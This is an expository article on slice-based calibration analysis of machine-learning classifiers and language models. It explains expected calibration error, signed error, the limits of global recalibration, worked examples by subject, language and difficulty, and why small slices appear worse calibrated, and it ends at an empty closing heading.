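# Slice-based reliability analysis of machine-learning classifiers

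## Calibration, slices and the errors an average can hide

Slice-based reliability analysis tests whether a machine-learning classifier's confidence is reliable in particular parts of its data, as well as on average. A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as scans into benign or malignant, or exam questions into answer A, B, C or D. Most classifiers also attach a probability to their output, and a classifier is calibrated when those probabilities match how often it is right. The usual check pools the whole test set, so confidence that is too high on one kind of input and too low on another can average out to a figure that looks perfect. Slice-based analysis repeats the check inside chosen subsets of the data (slices), such as the questions on one school subject or the scans from one hospital.

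### Confidence and calibration

A classifier's confidence on an input x, written f(x), is the probability it gives for an outcome or for its own answer being correct. Y is 1 if the outcome occurred (or the answer was correct) and 0 if not. An image classifier produces f(x) by turning its raw scores for each category, the logits, into probabilities that add up to one. For a language model, there are several ways to get f(x). *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compares three: asking the model in a follow-up to state a probability, reading off how much probability it puts on "true" against "false" when checking its own answer, and sampling 16 answers and counting how many agree. With one model and one set of 1,500 factual questions, the root-mean-square calibration error was 0.25 for the sampling method and at least 0.70 for the other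 two. A claim that a language model is well or badly calibrated therefore means little unless it states how the confidence was obtained.

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches observed frequency, so that about 70% of the cases given 70% turn out true. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p for every value p that the classifier uses. This check comes from meteorology. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, trace it to reliability tables of 1920, which grouped forecasts into bins and recorded how often the event followed. In the modern version, the reliability diagram, the analyst sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plots the share of correct predictions in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that confidence exceeded accuracy.

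Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, one of the papers that brought the diagram into deep learning, point out that it leaves out how many predictions fall in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) puts those counts back, as weights:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of predictions, |B_m| is the number in bin m, acc is the share of those that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. Suppose one bin holds 600 predictions with an average confidence of 0.90, of which 85% are correct, and the other holds 400 with an average confidence of 0.60, of which 65% are correct. The gap is 0.05 in both bins, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05. Moving the bin edges can change the result. Błasiok and Nakkiran's smooth calibration error (smECE) replaces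 the bins with smoothing over nearby confidence values and sets the smoothing width from the data.

### Signed error and the miscalibration field

ECE takes absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. The signed error does, because it averages outcome minus confidence, Y − f(x), over a set of cases. If a classifier gives a confidence of 0.80 and is right 70% of the time, the signed error is −0.10. Negative values indicate overconfidence, and positive values indicate underconfidence. In the two-bin example above, the signed error is −0.05 in the high-confidence bin and +0.05 in the low-confidence bin. Across all 1,000 predictions these errors nearly cancel, to −0.01, but ECE still detects them because it measures the gap separately at each level of confidence.

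What ECE cannot pick up is cancellation between inputs that share a confidence value. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, make the point by contrasting two averages that look much alike on paper:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y-f(X)\mid f(X)=p\,]$$

$$\delta(x)=\mathbb{E}[\,Y-f(X)\mid X=x\,]=P(Y=1\mid x)-f(x)$$

The lower formula gives the signed error δ(x) at each input x, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the miscalibration field. The upper formula is the average of δ(x) over all inputs with confidence p, so it can be zero at every p even when δ(x) is strongly positive on half of those inputs and strongly negative on the rest. Reliability diagrams, ECE and smECE all use the average at a given confidence.

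δ(x) cannot be measured directly from a test set, because each input usually appears once, with an outcome of 0 or 1, and a single outcome gives almost no information about a probability. Estimating δ(x) therefore requires pooling inputs, and one way to do this is by slice. A slice is a subset of the data defined by a rule on the input or its recorded attributes, such as "questions about chemistry" or "patients over 65". (A slice of people is usually called a "group".) The signed error of a slice is the average of δ(x) across it. Other methods estimate δ(x) without predefined slices, by averaging over inputs that a learned similarity measure places close together.

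A slice's calibration error is meaningful only if the slice can be identified before the outcomes are known, so the rule that defines it may not refer to the outcome. To illustrate how calibration can fail on part of the data, Matta and colleagues take the questions a model got wrong, where accuracy is zero and any confidence above zero is therefore too high. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster, who says 80% and is right on exactly 80% of those occasions, would also look overconfident if judged only on the 20% it got wrong.

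### Two slices that cancel

For example, a language model might answer 1,000 questions, each with a confidence of 0.80. Half the questions are in slice A and half are in slice B.

| | Answers | Confidence | Correct | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice A | 500 | 0.80 | 450 (90%) | +0.10 |
| Slice B | 500 | 0.80 | 350 (70%) | −0.10 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.80 | 800 (80%) | 0.00 |

All 1,000 answers fall into one bin, where average confidence is 0.80 and accuracy is 0.80, so ECE is zero. Narrower bins do not help, since the answers all have the same confidence, and neither does smoothing. The absolute-value signs in the ECE formula stand outside the average for each bin, and by the time they apply, +0.10 and −0.10 have already cancelled. (The percentages here are true rates. In a real sample of 500, chance would move them a little.)

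A model whose scores vary can have the same problem at any one confidence level as a model that assigns 0.80 to everything. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a medical example. A calibrated cancer-risk classifier assigns 0.6 to a set of patients, and 60% of them have cancer. The set could still consist of two equal-sized subgroups, one in which everyone has cancer and another in which 20% do. The score would then be wrong for every patient. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also found published work on calibration that treats a calibrated score as though it were the individual's true probability.

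### Why one global rule cannot repair it

The standard remedy for a miscalibrated classifier is recalibration, which leaves the classifier unchanged and adjusts its confidence using a rule fitted on held-out data with known outcomes. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a single number T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 moves confidence toward an even split between the categories and a T below 1 moves it toward certainty, but the predicted category stays the same. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a step function that never decreases, choosing the steps to minimise the squared difference between adjusted confidence and outcome.

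Both rules are global, in that they have no access to the slice. In the example, any such rule turns 0.80 into some new value c, and it is the same c for both slices. The signed errors become 0.90 − c in slice A and 0.70 − c in slice B, and they differ by 0.20 whatever c is. With two answer categories, a temperature of about 1.64 lowers 0.80 to 0.70. That repairs slice B exactly, but the error in slice A doubles to +0.20 and the overall signed error, which was zero, becomes +0.10. Isotonic regression would leave the scores alone, because the single value that minimises squared error across the 1,000 answers is their average outcome, 0.80. (With more than two categories, temperature scaling has slightly more room. Two inputs with the same top probability can have different logits underneath, and so come out with different confidences. This helps only if the difference happens to line up with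 the slices.)

Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) generalize this limit in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* by splitting a score's total squared-error loss into three parts: noise in the outcomes, real differences between inputs that the score does not capture, and error in the mapping from score to probability. Remapping the score changes only the mapping error. In the two-slice example, the total loss is 0.16 and the mapping error is already zero. If nothing further separates the answers within each slice, outcome noise accounts for 0.15 of the loss, and the difference between A and B that the score does not capture accounts for 0.01. The 0.01 is easy to overlook because squaring shrinks it, but it corresponds to an error of 0.10 on every answer.

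Global recalibration is still worth doing because one rule removes most of the error when a model is too confident nearly everywhere. *BAS* (2026) reports that isotonic regression cut the ECE of five language models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from typically 60–90% to low single digits. But the overall figure can improve while the error it hides, which comes from differences among equally confident answers, gets worse. In one test of Mistral-7B on questions about composers, *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) found that recalibration lowered the calibration part of the loss from 3.84 to 0.18, but the hidden part rose from 0.95 to 1.14. This can happen when recalibration maps distinct scores to the same value. Fitting a separate isotonic rule to each subgroup reduced the hidden part to an estimated zero.

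Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a similar pattern across twelve language models. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression both improved overall calibration, but their effect was uneven inside the miscalibrated regions, and they often worsened calibration where the model had been well calibrated. A correction has to use information about the input besides its score. Multicalibration is based on the same observation and requires approximate calibration within each of a specified set of groups, which may overlap.

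It makes sense to require calibration only down to a certain level of detail. In another example from Dey and colleagues, every answer has a confidence of 0.8, 80% are correct, and the wrong 20% all confuse minutes with hours. Anyone who can spot those conversion errors knows which answers are wrong, so the right confidence is 0 or 1 in every case, and a model with δ(x) = 0 throughout would have to assign 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one. Slice analysis requires only that average confidence match accuracy within subsets that somebody has reason to care about.

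### Who bears the error

A company that runs the model on all 1,000 questions expects 200 errors and gets 200, so the cancellation does it no harm in total. It does harm a user who asks only questions from slice B. That user sees 80%, expects 100 errors in 500 answers, and gets 150. If the user's policy is to double-check any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right, they will check none of these answers, although the slice's 70% accuracy means they should check all of them. A user who asks only questions from slice A gets 50 errors instead of the expected 100, and is only more cautious than necessary.

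Most users probably ask questions from one slice at a time. Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, argue that people rarely query a language model from a broad mixture of topics at any one time, so overconfidence in mathematics is just as much of a problem for a mathematics student even if underconfidence in history offsets it in the average. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, describe two users of one model, one interested in countries and the other in politics, who both see a confidence of 0.8 on every answer. In their worked example, 0.8 is perfectly calibrated overall, but 65% of answers are correct in one set of questions and 95% in the other.

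The overall figure also depends on the mixture of slices. Matta and colleagues describe calibration as a property of a confidence function paired with a distribution of questions, and a benchmark result guarantees nothing about the sub-populations on which a model is used. If slice B grew from half of the questions to four-fifths, accuracy would drop to 74% and the overall signed error would go from zero to −0.06, even with no change to the model.

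### Two meanings of "pre-specify"

People who discuss slice analysis often say that slices must be specified in advance. This can refer to either a limitation of the method or a safeguard for the person using it.

This method requires someone to divide the data into slices first, such as A and B above. An analyst who doesn't think to separate the unit-conversion questions won't find the fault in them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar raise this objection to slice-based approaches because, in language and images, the regions where the model's confidence is unreliable may not match any dataset label or any category a person would think of.

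The safeguard is to pre-specify each slice, which means fixing its rule before reading the outcomes used to test it. An analyst who tests 40 perfectly calibrated slices at the usual 5% level should expect about two of them to look miscalibrated by chance. Medical researchers face the same problem in clinical trials, where it is tempting to search through subgroups of patients until a treatment appears to work in one of them. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance on reporting randomised trials, warns that multiple analyses of the same data risk false-positive findings, and it rates analyses planned in the trial protocol as much more reliable than those chosen after looking at the data.

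A slice can meet either requirement without the other. Suppose an analyst reads through a model's mistakes, notices that many involve long questions, and defines the slice "questions of more than 40 words". The rule is explicit and the method has the input it needs, but a test on those same answers proves little because the mistakes suggested the rule. A search algorithm may propose a region that no person would have named. That region still counts as pre-specified if the analyst freezes its rule and then tests it on outcomes not used in the search.

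## How a slice analysis is done and what it has shown

A slice analysis needs a test set with known outcomes, the classifier's confidence on every case, and a list of slices. Analysts usually define the slices using labels already in the data, such as an exam question's subject, its language, or a patient's age. A label doesn't have to be an input to the classifier, but the analyst must be able to look it up without knowing the outcome, as with the length of a review or the hospital that sent a scan.

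### The procedure

The analyst writes a rule for each slice and puts every case into each slice whose rule it meets. Slices can overlap, so a chemistry question in Swahili belongs in both the chemistry slice and the Swahili slice. Other cases fit no slice. For example, Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, audited deepfake detectors by the age, gender and ethnicity of the person shown, and had to leave out fully software-generated faces because they showed no real person whose group could be recorded.

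The next step is to compute the signed error and the ECE inside each slice. Suppose a model answers 1,000 exam questions in three subjects, and in each subject it gives half its answers a confidence of 0.90 and the other half a confidence of 0.60. In history, 95% of the 0.90 answers and 70% of the 0.60 answers are correct. The figures are 85% and 50% in mathematics, and 80% and 70% in law.

| Slice | Share of data | Accuracy | Signed error (95% interval) | ECE |
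|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 40% | 82.5% | +0.075 (+0.04 to +0.11) | 0.075 |
| Mathematics | 40% | 67.5% | −0.075 (−0.12 to −0.03) | 0.075 |
| Law | 20% | 75.0% | 0.000 (−0.06 to +0.06) | 0.100 |
| All | 100% | 75.0% | 0.000 (−0.03 to +0.03) | 0.020 |

The signed error is an average, so its standard error is the standard deviation of Y − f(x) within the slice divided by the square root of the number of cases. For mathematics that is 0.435/√400, or about 0.022, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends intervals of this kind for language-model evaluations in general. They rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many cases follow a bell curve, but many slices have few cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that such intervals are usually much too narrow below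 a few hundred cases, and they recommend Bayesian and other alternatives.

ECE isn't a simple average, so analysts usually bootstrap a confidence interval for it. They draw a new sample of the same size from the slice, with replacement, and recompute the ECE. They repeat this about a thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. If the cases come in clusters, such as many video frames of one person, each draw has to take whole clusters, because treating related frames as independent makes the interval too narrow. Even a careful bootstrap tends to give values that are too high when the true error is small. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) gives an ECE with a clustered interval for every task, and a few of the estimates lie below their own intervals.

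The analyst then compares the slices with the overall figure. In the example, the overall ECE is 0.02, but the three slices average 0.08 when weighted by size. If the same bins are used throughout, that weighted average can never be lower than the overall ECE, because splitting a bin can only reduce how much errors cancel. Chance also inflates the ECE of small slices. Some gap is therefore expected, and its size is what matters. The analyst must also choose weights for the slices in any summary. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) gives each of six question domains equal weight, on the grounds that pooling all the cases would let the easy domains dominate and mask poor calibration in the hard ones.

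Last, the analyst reports the worst slice and its share of the data. Here the worst slice is law, which makes up 20% of the questions and has a worst-slice gap (its ECE minus the overall ECE) of 0.08. Without the share, a reader can't tell whether the problem affects one user in five or one in a thousand.

A bug in the analysis code can produce a worst-slice gap. A preliminary version of the deepfake paper reported significant differences between groups, which Biswas later traced to the way the code handled tied scores. The code sorted the images by confidence and cut the sorted list into bins of equal size. Images with the same confidence stayed in the order of the data file, which listed real and fake images in separate blocks, so a bin could contain only real or only fake images. In one case, a recalibrated detector gave every image an 83.8% probability of being fake, and 83.0% were fake.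 The true calibration error was 0.008, but the code returned 0.268. After Biswas broke the ties at random, the interval for every worst-slice gap included zero. However, the audit covered only 70 people, so it could have missed a modest difference.

### What signed error and ECE each miss

Law has the largest ECE in the table but a signed error of zero, because the model is overconfident by 0.10 on the law answers it gives with 0.90 confidence and underconfident by 0.10 on those it gives with 0.60 confidence. History and mathematics have the same ECE but opposite signed errors.

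The size of the signed error never exceeds the ECE, and the two are equal when the errors at every confidence level point the same way. If a slice has a signed error of −0.075 and an ECE of 0.075, its scores are too high or correct at every level. If the ECE is much larger than the size of the signed error, as in law, some scores need to go up and others down.

Imam (2026), in *Zuse*, describes a recent commercial model that reads a document and gives a probability for each of a fixed set of options, and tests it on about 20,000 items from 11 sources in 27 European languages. The largest version had an overall ECE of 0.016. Its ECE on individual sources ranged from 0.007 to 0.091, with an average of 0.035 when weighted by source size. Signed errors ranged from −0.091 (overconfident) to +0.071 (underconfident). The model was overconfident on knowledge questions and underconfident when judging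 whether sentences were grammatical. On the worst source, a Norwegian quiz, the signed error was as large as the ECE, so the model was overconfident across the whole range of scores.

The single temperature Imam fitted reduced the error on only 7 of the 11 sources, and the best temperatures for individual sources ranged from about 0.25 to 2.5. Imam founded the company that sells Zuse and ran this analysis after seeing the results. The same test items were also used to choose between versions of the model, so the reported errors are probably too low. But the sources were already separate datasets, and the pattern held in all three sizes of the model.

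### Exam subjects and few-shot recalibration

Li and colleagues made an early measurement of this kind on LLaMA-65B, a language model from 2023. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and found that the ECE was lower for the whole exam than for most of the subjects. In a mixture of five subjects, the combined ECE was 0.02. Each subject's own ECE was higher, by 250% in virology. Some of that difference was bound to appear, for the reasons given above, and MMLU subjects are small. The researchers say the small samples make some of their curves jagged, and they report the same pattern in XNLI, a larger dataset of sentence pairs in 15 languages.

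Li and colleagues' recalibration experiment is better evidence that the subjects really differ, because otherwise a correction tailored to each slice would have no advantage over a single correction for all of them. They trained a smaller model to read 20 questions from a slice, without the answers, and predict the slice's precision curve, which gives the share of correct answers among those above each confidence threshold. The curve can then be turned into an adjusted confidence. For training, they made 20,000 artificial slices by mixing subjects in random proportions, such as 80% abstract algebra and 20% virology, and computed each slice's true curve from the known answers. The training penalised overly optimistic predictions five times as heavily as overly cautious ones.

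On 2,000 new mixtures, this few-shot recalibration cut LLaMA-65B's average ECE from 0.109 to 0.074. The best single temperature for all subjects reduced it only to 0.099. Fitting a temperature to the same 20 questions with their answers raised it to 0.120, because 20 outcomes are far too few to estimate a calibration curve. The smaller model does better without the answers because it has already learned how LLaMA-65B behaves on each subject and needs the 20 questions only to identify the subjects in the mixture.

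Using each slice's true curve would have brought the ECE down to 0.016, so the method achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement. With PaLM 2 Large, a Google model that was better calibrated to start with, the ECE fell only from 0.063 to 0.053. The slice-specific curves were more useful for deciding which answers to trust. When Li and colleagues chose a confidence threshold for LLaMA-65B, aiming for 90% of the accepted answers to be correct, the threshold met the target in 89% of slices, compared with 59% when they used one curve for all subjects. However, it accepted only 39% of the correct answers, compared with 51% with the single curve.

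### One variable at a time

Variables such as age and length have no natural categories, so any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. In *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Kelly and Smyth (2023) plot a classifier's actual error rate and the error rate implied by its confidence against such a variable, smoothing both curves and adding 95% bands. The signed error at a given age or length is the implied error rate minus the actual one. To get a single number, which they call the variable-based calibration error, they divide the variable into ten bins of equal size and average the absolute values of the bins' signed errors.

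One example is a neural network that predicts heart disease, tested on 15,000 patients. After a standard recalibration, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 and its reliability diagram was close to perfect. But plotting the same predictions against age showed that they were underconfident by five percentage points or more for younger patients and clearly overconfident for older ones.

The error was much larger in a model that predicts from US census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Before recalibration, the model was overconfident at every age, and its ECE and error by age were both 0.207. The best recalibration of the scores lowered the ECE to 0.017, but the error by age was still 0.096 and reached 0.234 at the worst age. The model's confidence hardly changed with age, although it made far more mistakes on people around 50 than on the young or the old. Recalibration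 lowered confidence by a similar amount for everyone, so the model remained overconfident for people between 35 and 65 and became underconfident for those outside that range.

Kelly and Smyth also prove that neither measure can replace the other. A classifier with an ECE of zero can still have a large error by age, as with the two opposite slices earlier, and with two answer categories that error can reach 0.25. Conversely, suppose a classifier is right 75% of the time at every age, but randomly gives half its answers a confidence of 0.5 and the other half 1.0. Its error by age is zero and its ECE is 0.25. With more answer categories, the difference between the two measures can approach 0.5. They always agree when the classifier is overconfident at every score and every age, or underconfident at all of them, which is why they matched for the census model before recalibration.

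Not every variable exposes a problem. After recalibration, a model that classifies Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops as positive or negative had an ECE of 0.017 but a calibration error by review length of only 0.004. An analyst can compute this error for every available variable and start with those that have the largest values, which in the census data were years of education and age.

### Languages

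Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, sliced the test questions by language, so the slices did not depend on the models' results. They tested language models from eight families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters each, on a version of the MMLU exam translated into 14 other languages by human translators. Each slice had 1,000 questions, and confidence was the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer.

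Zhou and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.046 in English and an average of 0.231 in the other languages. The gap was much smaller for Qwen3, which had an ECE of 0.121 in English and 0.137 elsewhere, and Olmo 3 was slightly worse calibrated in English than in the other languages. In five of the eight model families, the 95% intervals for English and non-English did not overlap. Zhou and colleagues link the gap to training data. Qwen2.5, whose training text covered 29 languages, had a gap of 0.055, and its successor Qwen3, trained on 119 languages, had a gap of 0.016.

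Some of these ECE figures can't be right under the usual definition. Mistral 7B got 0.1% of the Bengali questions right, so its ECE there should be almost the same as its average confidence. The reported ECE of 0.497 would therefore mean an average confidence of about 0.5. That would give a Brier score (the average squared difference between confidence and outcome) of at least about 0.25, but the reported score is 0.117. Giving every bin equal weight, regardless of how many answers it held, could produce figures like these.

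The signed errors are safer because they need no bins. Llama's signed error was +0.025 in English and averaged +0.067 in the other languages, ranging from −0.020 in Yoruba to +0.190 in Japanese. With 1,000 questions the standard error is about 0.015, so chance doesn't explain the Japanese result. English therefore still differs from the other languages, but by much less than the ECE figures suggest. The direction of the difference also depends on the model. Llama was mostly underconfident outside English, whereas Aya, which was built for multilingual use, was overconfident in every language, including English. Zhou and colleagues advise against interpreting calibration where accuracy is at or below chance, which rules out Llama's result in Chinese, where its accuracy was 23% on four-option questions.

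In Imam's data, by contrast, the apparent differences between languages mostly came from the tasks. ECE reached 0.067 in some languages, but the Nordic ones contained the grammar and quiz items, on which the model was badly calibrated anyway. When Imam compared 26 languages on the same 400 translated reading and topic questions, the signed errors had a standard deviation of 0.015 across languages, close to the roughly 0.014 that sampling noise alone would produce. The two results are compatible because Zuse was built for these languages, while Llama's training concentrated on English. An analyst who slices by language without matching the questions could easily attribute a problem with the task to the language.

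### Difficulty

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence on six sets of questions. They preregistered the study, recording their planned analyses in advance. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% correct, a signed error of −0.09. The models tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school admission test and underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where nearly all their answers were right.

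Here "hard" means that the models scored badly, so the slices depend on the outcome. That makes it unsafe to conclude that models are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The same set can also be hard for one model and easy for another. On the logic puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4 was 71% confident and 45% correct, while OpenAI's o3 was 82% confident and 97% correct. The researchers dropped every question on which any model had failed to give a usable response, which left only 86 of the 230 puzzles.

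Michael and colleagues built the sixth set, LifeEval, to avoid this problem. A typical question states that an American man has lived to at least 25, and asks the model to guess his age at death and give the probability that the guess is correct to within 5 years. The margin can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, and a smaller margin makes the question harder whatever age the model guesses. US life tables supply the true probability that a guess falls within the margin. LifeEval is therefore a rare case in which researchers can calculate δ(x), the signed error at a single input, instead of estimating it by pooling many inputs.

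With a margin of 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%, a signed error of −0.246. With a margin of 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%, a signed error of +0.115. The pattern from the other question sets therefore appears even when difficulty is defined without using the results.

The models differed greatly in how much they adjusted their confidence. Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence grew almost one for one with difficulty, so its confidence barely responded to the margin. For the five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, overconfidence grew only about a sixth as fast as difficulty. Some of them may have memorized the life tables. An automated check found specific values from the tables in about 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The overall pattern held when Michael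 and colleagues kept only answers with no sign of this, although that left few answers from three of the reasoning models. Michael and colleagues had also originally planned to score LifeEval answers as right or wrong, but used the probabilities from the life tables instead.

The census model's errors by age also occur because its confidence responds too little to real differences in accuracy. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) reports the same problem in a classifier whose predictions are sliced by ethnicity and education. Among respondents with some college education, the classifier's average confidence was 0.56 for both Black respondents and those in the "Asian/Other" category, but its accuracy was 0.48 for Black respondents and 0.54 for the "Asian/Other" group. Every group had a negative signed error, from −0.017 to −0.116, so a global correction would help here,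 but the differences between groups would remain.

Newer models are also unevenly calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) breaks results down by question type and finds Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite severely overconfident on spatial and word-lookup questions but slightly underconfident on questions whose answers nobody could know. These types describe the questions themselves, so the comparison avoids the problem of defining difficulty by the score.

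### The advantages of a named slice

People can understand slices such as "questions in Japanese" or "patients over 65" without knowing how the classifier works, and can tell whether a new case belongs to one. They can also act on the results. Imam concludes that a customer who moves Zuse to a new kind of task should recalibrate it first, and that a new language on a familiar task needs less attention. A company can give a failing slice to the team that handles it, such as the Japanese product team or the clinic that treats older patients, and that team can label a sample of new cases each month to check whether the signed error has changed.

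Each named slice can also be given its own correction. For the census model, Kelly and Smyth used a small decision tree to split people into a few age bands, then recalibrated each band. The error by age fell from 0.096 to 0.021, and the ECE stayed at 0.016. Zhou and colleagues corrected each language separately. They combined probabilities from the internal layers of the model that were best calibrated for that language, then fitted a temperature. This lowered Llama's Brier score from 0.230 to 0.197, while a single temperature for all languages lowered it only to 0.226. They used 1,000 labelled questions per language to choose the layers, though 500 led to nearly the same choice.

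The statistics are also simple, because if the analyst fixed the slice before reading the outcomes, testing for overconfidence means testing whether the slice's average signed error differs from zero. The mathematics slice in the table has a signed error of −0.075 and a standard error of 0.022, so it is 3.4 standard errors below zero, which would be very unlikely if the average confidence were right. The test doesn't require bins, smoothing or a learned measure of similarity. Its confidence interval also limits how large an error could remain undetected after a null result. The law slice's signed error could be as far from zero as 0.06 in either direction, and ruling out an error of 0.03 would take about four times as many law questions.

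## Why small slices look worse calibrated than they are

A perfectly calibrated slice almost always has an ECE above zero. Chance moves its accuracy above or below its average confidence, and ECE counts a deviation in either direction as error. These deviations are larger in small slices, so small slices tend to have the highest ECE even when the classifier is equally well calibrated on all slices.

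### Dropping the sign

Suppose a classifier gives every case in a slice a confidence of 0.80, and the true rate is exactly 80%. In a sample of 100 cases, perhaps 77 or 84 turn out true, which makes the signed error −0.03 or +0.04. Over many samples, the signed errors average out to zero. The absolute errors, 0.03 and 0.04, are never negative, so they can't cancel and their average is above zero.

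Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this folding, because the part of the bell curve below zero folds over onto the positive side. If the true signed error is e and its estimate has standard error σ, the estimate's average absolute value is the mean of a "folded normal" distribution:

$$\mu(e,\sigma)=\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\;e^{-e^2/(2\sigma^2)}+e\,\bigl[2\Phi(e/\sigma)-1\bigr]$$

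Here Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z. When the true error is zero, the formula reduces to σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. This is the noise floor, the average score of a perfectly calibrated slice. For 100 cases at 80% confidence, σ is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04 and the noise floor is 0.032. For 10,000 cases, σ is 0.004 and the floor is 0.003.

The bias shrinks as the true error grows. With σ at 0.04, a true error of 0.04 in either direction produces an average absolute error of 0.047, and a true error of 0.10 produces 0.100, because the estimate then hardly ever crosses zero. The error is therefore exaggerated most in the best-calibrated slices. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, reports an average ECE of 0.263 for random 50-item subsets of a 771-item test and 0.240 for 500-item subsets. The sample size made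 little difference to the average because the model was badly miscalibrated. Individual results varied more in the smaller subsets, with a standard deviation of 0.038 for 50 items and 0.008 for 500, although subsets of 500 out of 771 overlap heavily, which makes them look more stable than fresh samples would be.

### More bins, more noise

Sorting a small slice into bins makes the problem worse. Suppose the 100 cases have confidences spread narrowly around 0.80 and are sorted into ten bins of ten. The standard error in each bin is 0.126, so the average absolute error is about 0.10. Averaging over the bins doesn't reduce this, because the errors are absolute values and can't cancel. With B equal bins, the noise floor is √B times as high as with one.

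| Cases in a perfectly calibrated slice | Average ECE, one bin | Average ECE, ten bins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.010 |

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) derives the equivalent result for squared error, where B bins add a bias of roughly B/n. The paper also shows how much error can cancel within wide bins. With 15 bins, a recalibrated image classifier appeared to have a calibration error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the error was at least twice that. The experiment used 25,000 test images, enough to fill many bins. On a small slice, an analyst has to choose between wide bins that hide errors and narrow bins that add noise.

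Roelofs, Cain and colleagues measured the net effect by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2022). They generated outcomes for artificial classifiers with known calibration error and confidences resembling those of real image classifiers. The usual ECE, with 15 bins of equal width, was most biased when the classifier was perfectly calibrated. Bins with equal numbers of cases gave less bias, and the best number of bins grew with the sample size. They also estimated that with fewer than 500 cases, only calibration errors above 10% can be reliably detected, and that detecting an error of 2% takes more than 10,000 cases.

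This bias also affects the worst-slice gap, which compares a small sample with a large one. In the earlier example with three exam subjects, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.032 on the 200 law questions and 0.014 on all 1,000 questions. Noise alone would produce a gap of about 0.018, compared with the 0.08 in the example. Choosing the worst of many slices inflates the gap further. If an analyst examines 20 perfectly calibrated slices, each with 100 cases at 80% confidence, the largest absolute error will exceed 0.085 about half the time.

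### One heart-attack model, four sample sizes

Sadatsafavi and colleagues demonstrated the bias with data from GUSTO, a trial of 40,830 heart-attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. They fitted a model to 8,830 of the patients to predict death using seven variables, such as age and blood pressure. They then tested the unchanged model on random samples of different sizes from the other 32,000 patients, and repeated the whole procedure 100 times.

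They used the integrated calibration index, which is common in medicine. It is the average absolute distance between the diagonal and a smooth curve of observed frequency against predicted risk. The index needs no bins, but it has the same bias as ECE because it takes absolute values. It averaged 13.0 per thousand on 500 patients and 4.4 on all 32,000. A perfectly calibrated model would have averaged 12.0 on 500 patients, so nearly all of the apparent error in the small sample was noise.

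For comparison, the researchers fitted a second model to only 500 patients, and it really was poorly calibrated. The table gives the index for both models, in thousandths, before and after the correction that Sadatsafavi and colleagues recommend.

| Patients tested | Well-calibrated model | After correction | Poorly calibrated model | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.0 | 6.7 | 19.4 | 14.4 |
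| 2,000 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 17.0 | 15.5 |
| 8,000 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 16.4 | 16.0 |
| 32,000 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 15.9 | 15.8 |

The poorly calibrated model's index is 3.6 times the well-calibrated model's on the full 32,000 patients, but only 1.5 times on 500 patients. In a fairness audit, a hospital might test the well-calibrated model on 32,000 patients from a majority group and 500 from a minority. Even if the model were equally reliable for both groups, its index would be about three times as high for the minority.

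### Subtracting the noise

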